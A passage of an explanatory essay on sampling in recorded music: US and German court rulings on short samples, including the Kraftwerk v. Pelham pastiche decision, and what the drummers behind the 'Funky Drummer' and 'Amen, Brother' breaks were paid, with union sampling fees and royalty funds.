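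Willey went further and proposed letting anyone use up to seven seconds of a recording without permission or payment. He argued that short samples don't replace sales of the original and may remind listeners of it. This is probably true of most samples, but at 120 beats a minute seven seconds is three and a half bars, longer than the two bars of "Super Freak" in "U Can't Touch This". A producer could loop a complete drum break throughout a hit without paying the owner or the drummer.

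LaPolt and Tyler opposed a compulsory licence mainly because artists would lose the right to refuse. They pointed out that O'Sullivan's ballad, about a man planning suicide after being left at the altar, was very personal to him. They also imagined a white supremacist sampling black musicians to promote his views. Payment would not resolve these serious objections. However, the right to refuse often belongs to a record company, which may ask for a high price when, as Willey notes, the musicians would have accepted a low one. Congress could fix the price and still let artists object to particular uses, but someone would then have to decide which objections to uphold.

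Their other arguments are weaker. LaPolt and Tyler said several artists would probably have withheld some of their music if they had known anyone could sample it. But songwriters have had to accept covers under a compulsory licence since 1909 and have kept publishing songs. LaPolt and Tyler also argued that the market worked well, citing deals such as the one behind Alexis Jordan's international hit "Happiness". The producer deadmau5 let her use his track in return for a royalty and part of the new copyright. But we can learn little from successful deals between established artists about the songs producers abandoned because they could not get permission.

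In January 2016, after two rounds of written comments and five public meetings, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2016) concluded that the evidence had not shown a need to change the law on remixes, a term it used to include sampling. It recommended clearer guidance on fair use and easier voluntary licensing. The music publishers' association NMPA (2016), which had lobbied against a compulsory licence for remixes, welcomed the conclusion as agreement that the change would damage creators. The department's announcement was more cautious, saying that the case for changing the law had not been made "at this time". The idea of a compulsory licence has since returned in *Where Melodies Emerge from Algorithms* (Kurtz, 2024), which argues for one covering AI-generated music.

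## When a short sample needs permission

Courts have not agreed on how many seconds a producer may sample for free. A two-second guitar sample needed a licence in one American case, while about 35 seconds of speech in another did not. The outcomes have depended on which copyright the owner relied on, whether listeners could recognise the source, and how the sample was used in the new record. American appeals courts still disagree about very short samples of recordings. In Germany, the Federal Court of Justice ruled in September 2026 that Moses Pelham's two-second loop of Kraftwerk percussion had been lawful since June 2021, but damages for earlier years remain in dispute.

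| Case | Sample | Right at issue | Permission needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Newton v. Diamond* (2004) | Three notes sung over a flute, 6 seconds | Composition | No |
| *Bridgeport v. Dimension Films* (2005) | Guitar notes, 2 seconds | Sound recording | Yes |
| *VMG Salsoul v. Ciccone* (2016) | Horn chord, 0.23 seconds | Both | No |
| *Estate of Smith v. Cash Money* (2017) | Speech, about 35 seconds | Composition | No (fair use) |
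| Kraftwerk against Pelham (2026) | Percussion, about 2 seconds | Both, and performers' rights | Not since June 2021 |

### Six seconds of "Choir"

American courts generally ignore copying too slight to matter, under a principle called *de minimis*. In music cases, they usually ask whether an average audience would recognise the copying.

The Beastie Boys' "Pass the Mic" (1992) loops six seconds of "Choir" by the jazz flautist James Newton. Newton had licensed his rights in the recording to ECM Records but kept the rights to the composition. The group paid ECM $1,000 to use the recording and did not ask Newton, who sued over the composition.

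The Ninth Circuit therefore had to separate what Newton had written from how he had played it. The written notes were C, D flat and C, sung over a C on the flute. On the record, Newton's voice and flute combined into a dense, unusual sound that few people would guess from the score. That sound was part of the performance, which the Beastie Boys had already licensed. The three notes occurred once and made up about 2% of a four-and-a-half-minute recording. The court held that this was too little to infringe. The Beastie Boys repeated the sample throughout their song, but this made no difference because the court measured the passage against Newton's piece.

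Judge Susan Graber dissented. Newton's experts had called the passage distinctive even as written, and she thought a jury should decide.

Under the majority's method, a drummer would have very little basis for a composition claim, while the owner of the recording has a much stronger claim. The drummer's tone, touch and small variations in timing count as performance rather than composition, and courts are reluctant to let anyone own the rhythm that remains.

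### "Get a license or do not sample"

N.W.A's "100 Miles and Runnin'" samples about two seconds of the guitar solo from Funkadelic's "Get Off Your Ass and Jam", where the guitarist plays the three notes of a chord in quick succession. The group lowered the sample's pitch and looped it to last about seven seconds, and it appears five times in the song. When a 1998 film included the song, Westbound Records, which claimed to own the Funkadelic recording, sued the film company in a Nashville court.

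The trial judge ruled for the film company because he thought even a fan of Funkadelic's leader, George Clinton, would not recognise the source unprompted. The Sixth Circuit, whose territory includes Tennessee, reversed his decision in 2005 and advised producers: "Get a license or do not sample." As the law firm Venable (2016) explains, the ruling makes a producer automatically liable even for an unrecognisable sample.

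The judges relied on section 114(b) of the Copyright Act, which gives the owner of a recording no rights over another recording that "consists entirely of an independent fixation of other sounds", even if it imitates the original. Fixation here means recording. The judges put great weight on the word "entirely". A record with any copied sound in it does not consist entirely of new sounds, so they concluded that the owner of the copied recording could object, however short the copied part.

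They also gave practical reasons for a fixed rule. The case had begun as part of a lawsuit with nearly 500 claims against about 800 defendants, and deciding by ear whether each sample was trivial would have taken an enormous amount of expert evidence. Once someone has proved the copying, the rule avoids that work.

The court also expected the market to keep licences affordable, since a producer could always re-record the passage if the owner asked for more than that would cost. The prices in the last section suggest otherwise. The typical advance for a sample was at least five times what a guitarist working alone earns at union scale for a three-hour session. Studio time would not explain the difference, and neither would the publisher's fee, which a producer who samples usually pays too. Many producers evidently paid more because they wanted the sound of the original record.

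### A quarter of a second in "Vogue"

Shep Pettibone produced Madonna's "Vogue" (1990) about ten years after he recorded "Love Break". According to Law Journal Newsletters (2016), he sampled a single horn hit from the earlier record, a four-note chord played by trumpets and trombones that lasted 0.23 seconds. His former assistant testified to the copying. Pettibone had made "Love Break" himself, but VMG Salsoul claimed to own both its composition and its recording, and sued him, Madonna and her record company. Loeb & Loeb's *VMG Salsoul LLC v. Ciccone* (2016) notes that the horns allegedly appeared in two forms, a single hit and a double one.

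Cronin recounts that the trial judge denied the horn hit any protection. The judge reasoned that the recording of it wasn't original because playing horns percussively was too common. Since drummers normally play percussively, the same reasoning would leave almost no single drum hit protected, including the snare stroke that Art Wood recorded for Roger Linn.

The Ninth Circuit decided *VMG Salsoul, LLC v. Ciccone* (2016) on the amount copied. The majority agreed with the trial judge that a general audience would not recognise the snippet as coming from "Love Break". The plaintiff's own expert had supplied good evidence for this. He first thought that the double hit in "Vogue" came from a double hit in "Love Break", but the producer had made it from the single hit. If a trained musician listening for copying could not trace the sound correctly, a general audience was unlikely to recognise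 it.

Graber wrote the majority opinion, Courthouse News reported. This time she had to answer the Sixth Circuit's reading of section 114(b). She argued mainly that the section's exemption for records made entirely of new sounds does not mean that every other record infringes. Similarly, a sign that lets cyclists cross a bridge free does not mean that pedestrians must pay. She also cited a 1976 congressional report stating that infringement occurs when someone reproduces all or any "substantial portion" of the actual sounds.

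The Sixth Circuit had set such history aside because nobody was sampling digitally when Congress first protected recordings. That is a fair reason to doubt that Congress had a view on samples, but it also makes it hard to believe that Congress meant to ban even the shortest ones in a sentence that limits owners' rights. Judge Barry Silverman dissented from Graber's opinion and, according to Cronin, thought the majority had no good basis for rejecting the Sixth Circuit's rule, but Graber has the better argument on the text of the statute.

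### Whether trivial copying harms anyone

The *de minimis* principle is based on the idea that nobody loses anything worth suing over. That is clearly true of sales, since nobody would play "Vogue" instead of buying "Love Break" to hear a quarter of a second of brass.

The Sixth Circuit was concerned with a different loss. A producer who samples takes the sound itself and so saves the cost of making it. Four horn players, one of them as leader, would earn $2,441.45 for a three-hour session at the union's 2026 scale. The producer saves money even if no listener can identify the chord. Graber replied that copyright protects original expression and does not reward labour or expense, a point the Supreme Court had made in the telephone directory case.

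Her reply is correct as law, but the money saved would have gone to horn players. They own no part of "Love Break" or "Vogue", and a licence fee would have gone to VMG Salsoul. Under the Sixth Circuit's rule, a producer therefore pays for the lost session, but none of the money goes to the players who lost the work. The rule might still help players indirectly, if a producer hires them to avoid the licence fee.

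Graber's test has another weakness for drums, because it measures what each owner lost but not how much the producer gained. A producer could take a kick from one record, a snare from another and a hi-hat from a third, and program a whole part with them. If no audience could recognise any of the sources, the new drum part might infringe nothing, although other people had played every sound.

Musicologize's *VMG Salsoul, LLC v. Ciccone* notes that the two appeals courts cannot both be right and that, as of 2026, the Supreme Court has not settled the question. *Morality in Vogue*, a law article on the dispute, says the Sixth Circuit's ruling shaped the music business for over a decade before the Ninth Circuit rejected it. Labels still have reason to be careful, because the owner of a sampled recording may be able to sue in Nashville, where the stricter rule applies, over a record sold nationally.

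Even in California, defending a sampling lawsuit can be expensive for a producer who wins. The trial judge had ordered VMG Salsoul to pay the defendants' legal fees, but the Ninth Circuit cancelled that order because the company had reasonably relied on the only earlier appeals ruling. For most producers, licensing a quarter-second horn sample or using a different sound would cost far less than defending a lawsuit over it.

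### Playing it again

The two courts agree that section 114(b) lets a producer have musicians copy a recorded passage note for note, matching the tuning, the microphones and the tape hiss, without owing the owner of the original recording anything. She can loop the new version like any other sample, and she or her label owns it.

Replaying a sample avoids copying the recording only if every sound is new. If a producer replays a bass line and drum break but leaves one original snare hit underneath, she has copied part of the recording, and in Nashville she would need a licence for that hit. As with any interpolation, she may also need the publisher's permission.

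In the last section's example, replaying the passage would have saved the $20,000 owed to the record company, minus the cost of the musicians and the studio. Replaying also leaves one fewer owner who can refuse permission.

The Sixth Circuit's rule matters most for drum breaks, because the pattern may not be protected as a composition. Copying one snare stroke from "Funky Drummer" requires a licence under the rule, but hiring a drummer to reproduce the whole break may not. This makes more sense as protection for the company that paid to record Clyde Stubblefield than as protection for what he invented. Replaying the break does at least create a session for another drummer, though Stubblefield would get nothing from it.

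Section 114(b) limits only the copyright in recordings, and a performer may have other rights. In 1988 the Ninth Circuit let the singer Bette Midler sue Ford over a television advertisement in which one of her former backing singers imitated her voice. The ruling protected a distinctive, widely known voice that an advertiser had deliberately imitated. A session drummer would find it hard to show that the public knows her snare sound in the same way.

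### Thirty-five seconds of Jimmy Smith

A sample too long to dismiss as trivial can still be fair use, a defence that Judge Duffy did not consider in his Biz Markie opinion. In "Jimmy Smith Rap" (1982), the jazz organist Jimmy Smith says that jazz is the only real music that will last and dismisses everything else as here today and gone tomorrow. Drake's "Pound Cake" (2013) opens with about 35 seconds of this speech. Drake cut the references to jazz, so Smith seems to say that only real music will last.

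Drake's side had licensed the recording but not the composition, which here meant the words. Smith's estate sued. In 2017 a federal judge in New York ruled that this was fair use, because Drake had turned a claim about the superiority of jazz into a claim that any real music lasts, whatever its genre. The judge also found no sign that "Pound Cake" took buyers away from Smith's track. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2020.

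Few producers could use this argument to defend a drum sample. Drake altered an opinion Smith had stated, but a drum break contains no opinion to alter, and most producers loop it to carry a groove, as it did on the original record. The defence has also become harder to use since 2023, when the Supreme Court held, in a case about Andy Warhol's portraits of Prince, that giving a work a new meaning is not enough by itself if the new version serves much the same commercial purpose as the old one.

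### Kraftwerk against Moses Pelham

German courts have spent far longer on a drum loop. In 1997 the producer Moses Pelham took about two seconds of percussion from Kraftwerk's "Metall auf Metall" (1977) for "Nur mir", a song by the rapper Sabrina Setlur. He slowed it very slightly and looped it behind the song, according to heise online's *Music Quote Release*. Two of Kraftwerk's founders, Ralf Hütter and Florian Schneider-Esleben, sued in 1999. *Metall auf Metall* (Klassen-Rock, 2026) reports that they sought an injunction, damages and the destruction of the records, and that a Hamburg court ruled for them in 2004. They relied on their rights as makers of the recording and as performers. They later also claimed copyright in the rhythm sequence, according to IP Law Group's *Kraftwerk sampling and the long legal echo of Metall auf Metall*.

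In 2008 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest court for civil cases, took much the same view as the Sixth Circuit. It reasoned that the law protects a record company's effort and expense in making a recording, and that every fragment of the recording is a product of that effort. German law then had a "free use" rule for new works that drew on older ones, but the court refused to apply it to someone who could have recorded the sounds himself. In 2012 it explained that the test was whether an average music producer could have done so with the equipment of the time. Pelham lost because such a producer could have recreated the sequence in 1997.

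American law lets a producer replay a passage to avoid a licence, while the German rule required replaying wherever it was possible. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court overturned that result in 2016 because it restricted artistic freedom too much. The court reasoned that using the original sounds is part of hip-hop's style, so a replayed version is not an equal substitute. The chance to buy a licence is not an equal substitute either, because the owner can refuse to sell one.

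The Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's Court of Justice how European law applied. In 2019 that court ruled that unlicensed sampling infringes the record maker's rights unless the fragment is changed enough to be "unrecognisable to the ear" (Lacourt, 2026, *CJEU*). It also ruled that Germany could not keep a general free-use rule that EU law did not provide for.

This test resembles Graber's but starts from the opposite presumption. She excuses slight copying unless an average audience would recognise it. The European court treats even a very short sample as copying unless the producer has disguised it. Suppose a producer copies a single snare hit and leaves it unaltered. No audience could name the record, so Graber would probably excuse the copying. Under the European wording, the label could argue that the unaltered hit needs a licence.

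The European court did not say who must be able to recognise a sample. In 2020 the Federal Court of Justice applied the standard of an average listener and found that the Kraftwerk sequence was still recognisable in "Nur mir", despite a slight change of speed.

### Sampling as pastiche

On 7 June 2021 Germany introduced a copyright exception for caricature, parody and pastiche, based on an EU directive. A Hamburg appeals court decided in 2022 that "Nur mir" was a pastiche, and the Federal Court of Justice sent the case back to the EU court to ask what "pastiche" meant. The IPKat's *CJEU delivers pastiche-style judgment on … pastiche* (2026) traces the question partly to an opinion in the 2019 case, where an adviser doubted that the separate exception for quotations would cover a sample like Pelham's.

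The Court of Justice of the European Union answered on 14 April 2026. Its *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for ‘pastiche’* (2026) presents the exception as a balance between copyright and artistic freedom. A pastiche must remind people of an existing work, differ noticeably from it, and use protected parts of it in a recognisable artistic or creative dialogue with that work. The dialogue may be an open imitation of style, a tribute, or a humorous or critical treatment, and the new work may use samples. Szczepanski's *Kraftwerk Case* (2026) notes that the court refused to make this a catch-all exception and excluded plagiarism.

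The Federal Court of Justice applied the definition on 3 September and found for Pelham. Fiedler (2026), in *Zwei Sekunden Kraftwerk, 27 Jahre Rechtsstreit*, explains that the judges still regarded the two seconds as copying that interfered with Kraftwerk's rights, but the exception made it lawful. The reference only has to be recognisable to someone who knows the original. The use also must not harm normal sales of the original or unreasonably damage its owner's interests.

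The two European tests favour samples at opposite extremes. If a producer filters a drum loop until no one can recognise it, she is protected under the 2019 ruling. If she presents it openly as a tribute, she can call it a pastiche. The risk is greatest when listeners can recognise a break but she uses it only because it sounds good. Pelham's lawyer, Andreas Walter, told Schwarzkopp (2026), in *BGH entscheidet pro Moses Pelham im Rechtsstreit mit Kraftwerk*, that secret borrowing remains unlawful, but this is true only if the sample is still recognisable.

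It is not obvious, though, why the sampling in "Nur mir" is lawful. The sample is a rhythm that runs continuously under a rap song, as in many hip-hop records. The German record industry's association, the BVMI, objected that if moving a recognisable sample into another genre and surrounding it with different music is enough for a dialogue, nobody can tell which commercial samples still need a licence. Its chairman, Florian Drücke, warned of a free pass for unlicensed sampling and said that the limits of free use also mattered for generative AI. The association represents companies that sell licences, but its objection is strong. The judges accepted the Hamburg court's findings about this song, and a producer with a different loop cannot easily tell whether hers would qualify. Later cases may make this clearer. In October, *OLG Frankfurt setzt sich in Urteil mit Pastiche-Schranke auseinander*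 (Schlinger, 2026) reported that an appeals court in Frankfurt had considered the pastiche exception in another music dispute.

The Federal Court of Justice's September ruling covers only the period since June 2021, although Klassen-Rock writes that the court has now given the final ruling. A statement by Pelham's law firm on The Legal 500 (2026) describes how the courts have divided the dispute.

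| Period | Position |
|---|---|
| Up to December 2002 | Pelham has won |
| December 2002 to June 2021 | Courts found infringement; Pelham has complained to the Constitutional Court |
| Since 7 June 2021 | Lawful as a pastiche |

The firm says the song earned most of its money in the first period. If so, the September ruling matters much more to other producers than to the two sides, since a song from 1997 probably sold few copies after 2021. Hütter stresses that the courts ruled for Kraftwerk on the years from 2002 to 2021 and that Pelham still owes damages for them. Preiss (2026) reported in *Kraftwerk sample saga heads to next chapter after German copyright ruling* that a decision affecting those damages was due before the end of 2026.

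## What the drummers on sampled records were paid

Clyde Stubblefield and Gregory Coleman played two of the most widely sampled drum breaks in recorded music, and neither seems to have received a royalty from the records that used those breaks. Other people held the rights, and many producers never asked anyone's permission. Since 1995, the AFM, the American musicians' union, has had a deal with the record companies under which a label that licenses a sample pays $400 for the first sample from a recording, to be shared among the session players. That amount hasn't risen in more than thirty years.

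### "Funky Drummer"

James Brown's band recorded "Funky Drummer" in Cincinnati on 20 November 1969, and King Records released it as a two-part single in 1970. Abramson wrongly dates the recording to 1971. About five and a half minutes into the full nine-minute take, the band stops and Stubblefield plays alone for eight bars, or roughly 20 seconds. Brown had just told him to keep the same beat instead of playing a solo, so the most famous part of the record is more or less what Stubblefield had already been playing.

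He plays steady sixteenth notes on the hi-hat and strong snare strokes on beats two and four, with several much softer strokes, called ghost notes, in between. A simple drum machine pattern, in which each step is either on or off, loses most of the ghost notes' effect, so producers had a good reason to copy the record instead of programming the beat.

Users of the database WhoSampled have listed well over a thousand songs that sample the record, including Public Enemy's "Fight the Power" and LL Cool J's "Mama Said Knock You Out". Brown's record company encouraged the sampling. In 1986 it put the full take on a compilation, *In the Jungle Groove*, along with a three-minute track made largely by looping the break.

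Brown is the only credited songwriter. Polydor took over his recordings from King in 1971, and Universal now owns them. A producer who cleared the break would therefore have paid Universal and perhaps Brown's publisher. Stubblefield, who died in 2017, had played for a wage. He said late in life that the people who used his beats had neither paid nor credited him, and that the lack of credit bothered him more than the lack of pay. He had no health insurance when he developed cancer, and Prince, who admired his playing, privately paid about $90,000 of his medical bills.

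### "Amen, Brother"

The Winstons, a soul band from Washington, D.C., needed a B-side for their 1969 single "Color Him Father". In about twenty minutes, they put together an instrumental using the gospel song "Amen" and a Curtis Mayfield guitar riff, and lengthened it with a break by their drummer, Gregory Coleman. The break lasts four bars, or seven seconds at about 137 beats a minute. Coleman keeps the song's beat going for two bars, delays a snare hit in the third, and leaves the first beat of the fourth empty before playing a syncopated figure and an early cymbal crash. The band's leader, Richard Spencer, later said he had directed the break, but another member, Phil Tolotta, gave Coleman all the credit.

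Spencer won a Grammy for writing "Color Him Father", but the B-side got little attention until a compilation for DJs included it in 1986. Hip-hop producers slowed the break down, as on N.W.A's "Straight Outta Compton". In the early 1990s, British dance producers sped it up, cut it into single hits and rearranged them into new patterns, which became the basis for much of jungle and drum and bass. On many of these records, the producer made a new rhythm from Coleman's drum sounds, much as a programmer did with Art Wood's on a record made with a Linn drum machine. WhoSampled's users have found the break in more than 6,000 songs.

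Spencer learned about all this only in 1996, when a music executive contacted him hoping to buy the master tape. He concluded that it was too late to sue, because American law allows three years for a copyright claim. He may have had bigger problems than the time limit, since each new infringing release generally starts a new three-year period. Courts were reluctant to protect drum patterns, which would have hurt a claim over the composition, and to sue over the recording he would have had to prove that he owned it. Accounts of the case usually call Spencer the copyright holder without saying which copyright he held, and Metromedia, the label that released the single, closed in the 1970s. Many of the people he might have sued were small producers in Britain who had earned very little.

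In 2015 two British DJs, Martyn Webster and Steve Theobald, ran an online appeal for Spencer that raised about £24,000, or roughly £4 for each song on WhoSampled's list. Coleman got nothing because he had died in Atlanta in 2006, reportedly homeless. Spencer, who had earlier condemned the sampling as plagiarism, thanked the donors and said he was flattered that people wanted to use something he had made. The appeal was generous, but fans will only raise money this way for a famous break, and only if somebody from the session is still alive.

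### Recordings made before 1972

Both records date from 1969, and federal copyright did not cover American sound recordings made before 15 February 1972. As Abramson notes, owners of older recordings had to rely on whatever claims state law allowed. An online text from the University of Oregon describes this protection as patchy: courts in some states recognised it, but an owner needed a costly lawsuit to find out how far it went. New York's highest court ruled in 2005 that state law could protect old recordings against unauthorised reissues. A reissue copies a whole record, though, and the ruling did not settle whether anyone could loop a seven-second drum break in a new song.

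Even the Sixth Circuit's strict rule on sampling left this question open. The court was interpreting the federal statute in a case about a 1975 Funkadelic recording, so its rule did not directly cover someone who sampled "Funky Drummer" in the 1980s or 1990s.

Congress closed most of the gap in October 2018 with the Music Modernization Act. The owner of an older recording can now sue in federal court for much the same remedies as a copyright owner, but must list the recording with the Copyright Office before claiming statutory damages. Protection for records first published between 1957 and February 1972 lasts until 15 February 2067.

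None of this would have entitled Stubblefield to licence fees for his break, since the new rights belong to whoever owns the recording. Weak protection before 1972 explains why some producers thought they could sample old records without paying, but with stronger protection the money would have gone to Brown's record company.

### Four hundred dollars a sample

In 1987, a law review article suggested that the AFM should set a minimum payment for sampling. The union got one in 1995, when it added a side letter on sampling to its main contract with the labels (now called the SRLA).

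When a label licenses out an old recording for sampling, that label has to pay the union's fund, and the label releasing the new record does not. Abramson's example is MC Hammer's "U Can't Touch This", which samples Rick James's "Super Freak". If one company owns "Super Freak" and another releases Hammer's record, Hammer's company pays the owner a licence fee, and the owner then owes the fund a payment. A label that samples a record from its own catalogue pays no licence fee but still has to pay the fund.

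The American Federation of Musicians' 2017–2020 agreement sets the payment at $400 for the first sample from a recording and $250 for each further sample from the same recording. A loop that runs through the whole new song counts as one sample. Remixes of the new song require no extra payment.

A label that earns more than $25,000 from licensing the sample for a new record owes 2% of all that income, including the first $25,000, minus the lump sums it has already paid. For example, if a label licenses one sample for $60,000, 2% is $1,200. The label has already paid $400, so it owes another $800.

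| Licence income | Samples taken | Lump sums | 2% of income | Still to pay | Total for the players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 1 | $400 | – | – | $400 |
| $60,000 | 1 | $400 | $1,200 | $800 | $1,200 |
| $60,000 | 2 | $650 | $1,200 | $550 | $1,200 |

The $20,000 in the first row comes from the earlier example, in which a single sold 500,000 copies and the sampled record company earned four cents a copy. At that rate, the single would have to sell more than 625,000 copies before the label owed the players more than $400.

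The American Federation of Musicians' 2026 packet for members gives the same lump sums but says they apply unless the new song generates more than $25,000 in revenue. That threshold would be much easier to reach, because a new song can earn $25,000 while the sample's owner receives a fraction of it. The contract, however, defines gross revenues as the fees that the company receives "from the licensing of the sample(s)". The packet is a summary and probably oversimplifies the rule, unless the union renegotiated the clause after 2020 without changing any of its figures.

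Consumer prices in the United States have a little more than doubled since 1995. The fee is still $400, but it would have to be about $870 to buy as much as it did then. Union scale for a three-hour session has risen from $409.28 in July 2017 to $488.29, so a label now pays less to sample a whole band than to hire one player for a session.

The $400 fee looks even smaller next to what the agreement normally requires when a label reuses a recording. A label that uses one record to make a different record generally owes the original players what it would owe them for a new session, apart from the health contribution. For ten players, that would be at least $4,882.90 in wages at 2026 rates. Sampling is an exception, and the $400 settles all of the label's obligations to the players, including wages, pension contributions and fees for new uses. The exception covers both a two-second snare loop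 and an eight-bar passage that an entire hit is built on. Labels would presumably defend it by saying that nobody would license a snare loop on the normal terms, and for short loops they would probably be right.

Because the fee is flat, it takes a larger share of cheaper licences. A label that licenses a sample for $1,000 owes the fund 40% of that, while one that gets $25,000 owes 1.6%. This is odd if the aim is to let players share in a sample's success, but it does ensure that they get something from small deals.

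### Who gets the money

The label sends the money to the Special Payments Fund rather than to the players, with a report naming the musicians "if known". According to Abramson, in 1999 the fund pooled this money and divided it by its usual formula, based on recent union wages, so a drummer who had retired before his record became popular with samplers got nothing. The player in the AFM's worked example of the formula, who had earned a few hundred dollars a year from sessions, would have received $2.92 of each $400, even if he had not played on the sampled record.

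The rule has since changed. Under the 2017–2020 agreement, the fund must divide each payment equally among the identifiable musicians who played on the sample or whose services were connected with it. SRSPF's *Main Annual Distribution*, the fund's guide to its payments, confirms that sampling money now goes to musicians on the sampled song.

The guide and the contract do not quite match on which musicians share the fee. In the guide's example, ten musicians played on a song and each gets $40, before administrative costs and payroll taxes. If the fund always counts everyone on the song, a drummer whose solo break is the only thing a producer copied gets a tenth of the fee, and the other nine musicians get the rest. Under the contract she could get more, because she alone plays on the sample. But the contract also includes musicians who rendered services "in connection with" the sample, and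 the fund may read that phrase as covering the whole band. A label's session report will usually show who played on a song, but somebody would have to listen to each sample to work out who plays on it.

The fund holds back any sampling payment under $25, and if further payments don't bring it up to $25 within the next two years, the money goes back into the sampling account for other musicians. Split equally among 17 players, $400 comes to $23.53 each, so the players on a record with a large horn and string section may get nothing from a single sample.

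The agreement also excludes symphonic recordings and royalty artists, including bands with royalty contracts. The AFM's general counsel told Abramson that royalty artists were excluded because they negotiate much broader contracts than session players do. A footnote in the contract Abramson read in 1999 promised separate talks about symphonic samples, and the 2017–2020 agreement still contained that promise.

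These rules would have done little for either drummer. Coleman belonged to a band, so if the Winstons' contract paid a sufficient royalty, he was excluded. Stubblefield had a better case, since the clause can cover old recordings if the session came under an AFM contract. But producers had already made many of the best-known records with his break before 1995. The clause also applies only to authorised samples, so if a producer samples a record in secret, the label receives no fee and the drummer has no $400 to share.

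### Abramson's proposal

Abramson argued in 1999 that Congress should give musicians a right to payment for sampling that did not depend on owning a copyright. Whoever released a record containing a sample would pay a fee into an independent fund, which would pass it to the musicians who played on the sample. If nobody could identify them, the money would go to recording musicians generally, under the existing formula. Royalty artists and orchestras would also receive payments.

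Abramson's plan differed from the side letter mainly in who paid and when. The sampler would owe the fee even if the copyright owner couldn't demand a licence because the sample was too short or counted as fair use. The plan would also bind labels that had never signed a union contract. The unions and labels would negotiate the rate, with arbitration if they failed to agree, and Abramson suggested starting at $400.

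Abramson expected his plan to cost samplers very little, since owners who no longer had to pay the union's fund could lower their licence fees by about the same amount. That is plausible for a licensed sample of a session player's work, but lower fees don't help someone whose sample is free today. A producer who builds a drum part from unrecognisable single hits on three records might owe the copyright owners nothing under the Ninth Circuit's approach. Abramson's plan would charge her $1,200, which is more than a drummer working alone earns at union scale for a three-hour session.

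Abramson would probably have welcomed that comparison, because he complained that the side letter didn't make sampling expensive enough for producers to consider hiring musicians instead. He also thought the fee was too low to stifle anyone's work, but that was too optimistic for records with many samples. At $400 each, the 23 samples in Public Enemy's "Night of the Living Baseheads" could have cost $9,200 if they came from 23 different records, before any payment to the owners.

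The main objection to the plan is that session players had already agreed to a fixed fee. Abramson answered that neither side could have set a price for sampling when James Brown's band recorded "Funky Drummer". They might have expected someone to use the song in a film, and the AFM had bargained for payments for such uses, but nobody expected producers to cut out eight bars and build other songs on them. He therefore considered the licence fees a windfall and saw no reason why the owner should keep all of it.

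This argument is persuasive for records made before the mid-1980s. It is much weaker for a session in 1999, because by then everyone in the business knew about sampling and the union had a contract that covered it. A law limited to older recordings would have answered the objection better than one that covered every recording. It would also have sent the money to the players with the strongest claim, though many of them would have been hard to trace.

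Opponents of legislation could also argue that the side letter had already solved the problem. In 1999, Abramson's best reply was that the money went into a pool instead of to the people on the record. The fund has since fixed that, so the case for legislation now rests more on the size of the fee, the excluded musicians and unlicensed samples.

Royalty artists are harder to fit into Abramson's argument. He conceded that their contracts protected them well enough, but he wanted samplers to pay for their work anyway. Otherwise producers could avoid the fee by sampling bands such as U2, and somebody would have to check whether a session player was accompanying the band on each record. This makes sense as a way of protecting session work, but it is less convincing as compensation, since it pays people who by his own account don't need legal protection.

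### Shares set by statute

Congress has never passed such a law, but Abramson relied on two precedents in which it had given session players a share of money from other sources without giving them a copyright.

The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 put a royalty on digital recorders and blank digital media, because the industry feared that people would make perfect copies at home instead of buying records. The U.S. Code allots two-thirds of the royalty to a fund for sound recordings and 2⅝% of that fund to non-featured musicians, who therefore get 1.75% of the total. Few musicians received any of this money. Schaffner told union members in 2004 that the payments went to players on the year's best-selling records, which meant the top five or ten in some years and as many as 150 in others.

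The second precedent has produced far more money. In 1995 Congress gave the owners of recordings the right to be paid when digital services play their recordings. Section 114 of U.S. copyright law now divides the royalties from internet radio and similar services as follows.

| Recipient | Share | On $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the recording | 50% | $50,000 |
| Featured artist | 45% | $45,000 |
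| Non-featured musicians | 2.5% | $2,500 |
| Non-featured singers | 2.5% | $2,500 |

The musicians' share is small, but they didn't have to negotiate for it record by record, and a buy-out with the label doesn't cancel it. AFM Local 655's *Membership Benefits* (2025) reports that the fund for session players and singers grew from about $300,000 in its first distribution, in 2001, to nearly $75 million in 2023. That total also includes foreign royalties, such as those from record rental in Japan. SAG-AFTRA, the union that represents singers on records, says more than 42,000 performers received an average of about $1,500 in 2020.

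Stubblefield died in 2017, the year before the Music Modernization Act brought recordings made before 1972 into the same digital royalty system as later ones. Digital services previously had no clear federal duty to pay for these older recordings. The act would have helped him, because it gives the session players on "Funky Drummer" a claim to part of the royalties when internet radio plays it. The act does not mention samples, so it is much less clear that a drummer counts as having performed on a record that only samples her break.

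These funds also show that administrators can find session players, though the work is slow. AFM Local 655 says a small staff had to research more than 9,000 recordings for one distribution because foreign collecting societies and music services never name the session players. *Music Notes*, an online article about these royalties, says the fund pays on the basis of a census or survey rather than for every recording.

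A sampling fund would also need a record of which old recordings appear in which new ones. In Britain, PPL's *What is a sample?* asks the owners of a new recording to identify any samples when they register it. A similar duty in the United States would have made Abramson's plan easier to run, but it would also have required producers to report the uncleared samples they had most reason to hide.

The politics of the 1995 law were unusually favourable to players because the labels wanted the new right and needed the musicians' and singers' unions to support it. In a 1994 memorandum, reprinted in the American Federation of Musicians' (AFM) 2017–2020 agreement, the labels promised performers 1% of their receipts from digital uses outside the statutory licence. The unions made that promise a condition of their active support. The AFM later redirected its half to its pension fund, so that money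 no longer goes to the players on particular recordings. Abramson's plan gave the labels no such reason to cooperate. They would have stopped paying $400 when they licensed a sample out, but would have had to pay it whenever they released a record containing a sample.

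## How programmers came to be credited, and how AI use is labelled

During the 1980s, record companies began to name drum programmers on album sleeves, though American law didn't require it. When listeners moved to streaming, they no longer saw many of those names, and the industry has since been rebuilding credits as data. In July 2026 the record companies' trade bodies proposed two labels for recordings made with generative AI. Under their definitions, a song with a human singer and AI-generated drums could get either label, while the same song with a drum machine would need no label.

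### Names on the sleeve

Five well-known records show how differently labels credited machine-made and sampled parts.

| Record | Named | Not named |
|---|---|---|
| Prince, *1999* (1982) | Prince, for producing, arranging, composing and performing | Anyone as drum programmer |
| Michael Jackson, "Thriller" (1982) | Synthesiser players and a synthesiser programmer | Anyone for the drums |
| Peter Gabriel, "Red Rain" (1986) | Jerry Marotta (drums), Stewart Copeland (hi-hat), Chris Hughes (Linn programming) | The players whose drum hits the Linn contained |
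| Michael Jackson, "Bad" (1987) | John Robinson (drums), Douglas Getschal (drum programming) | The source of the programmed sounds |
| Portishead, "Glory Box" (1994) | Isaac Hayes, as a co-writer and as the artist sampled | The other musicians on Hayes's recording |

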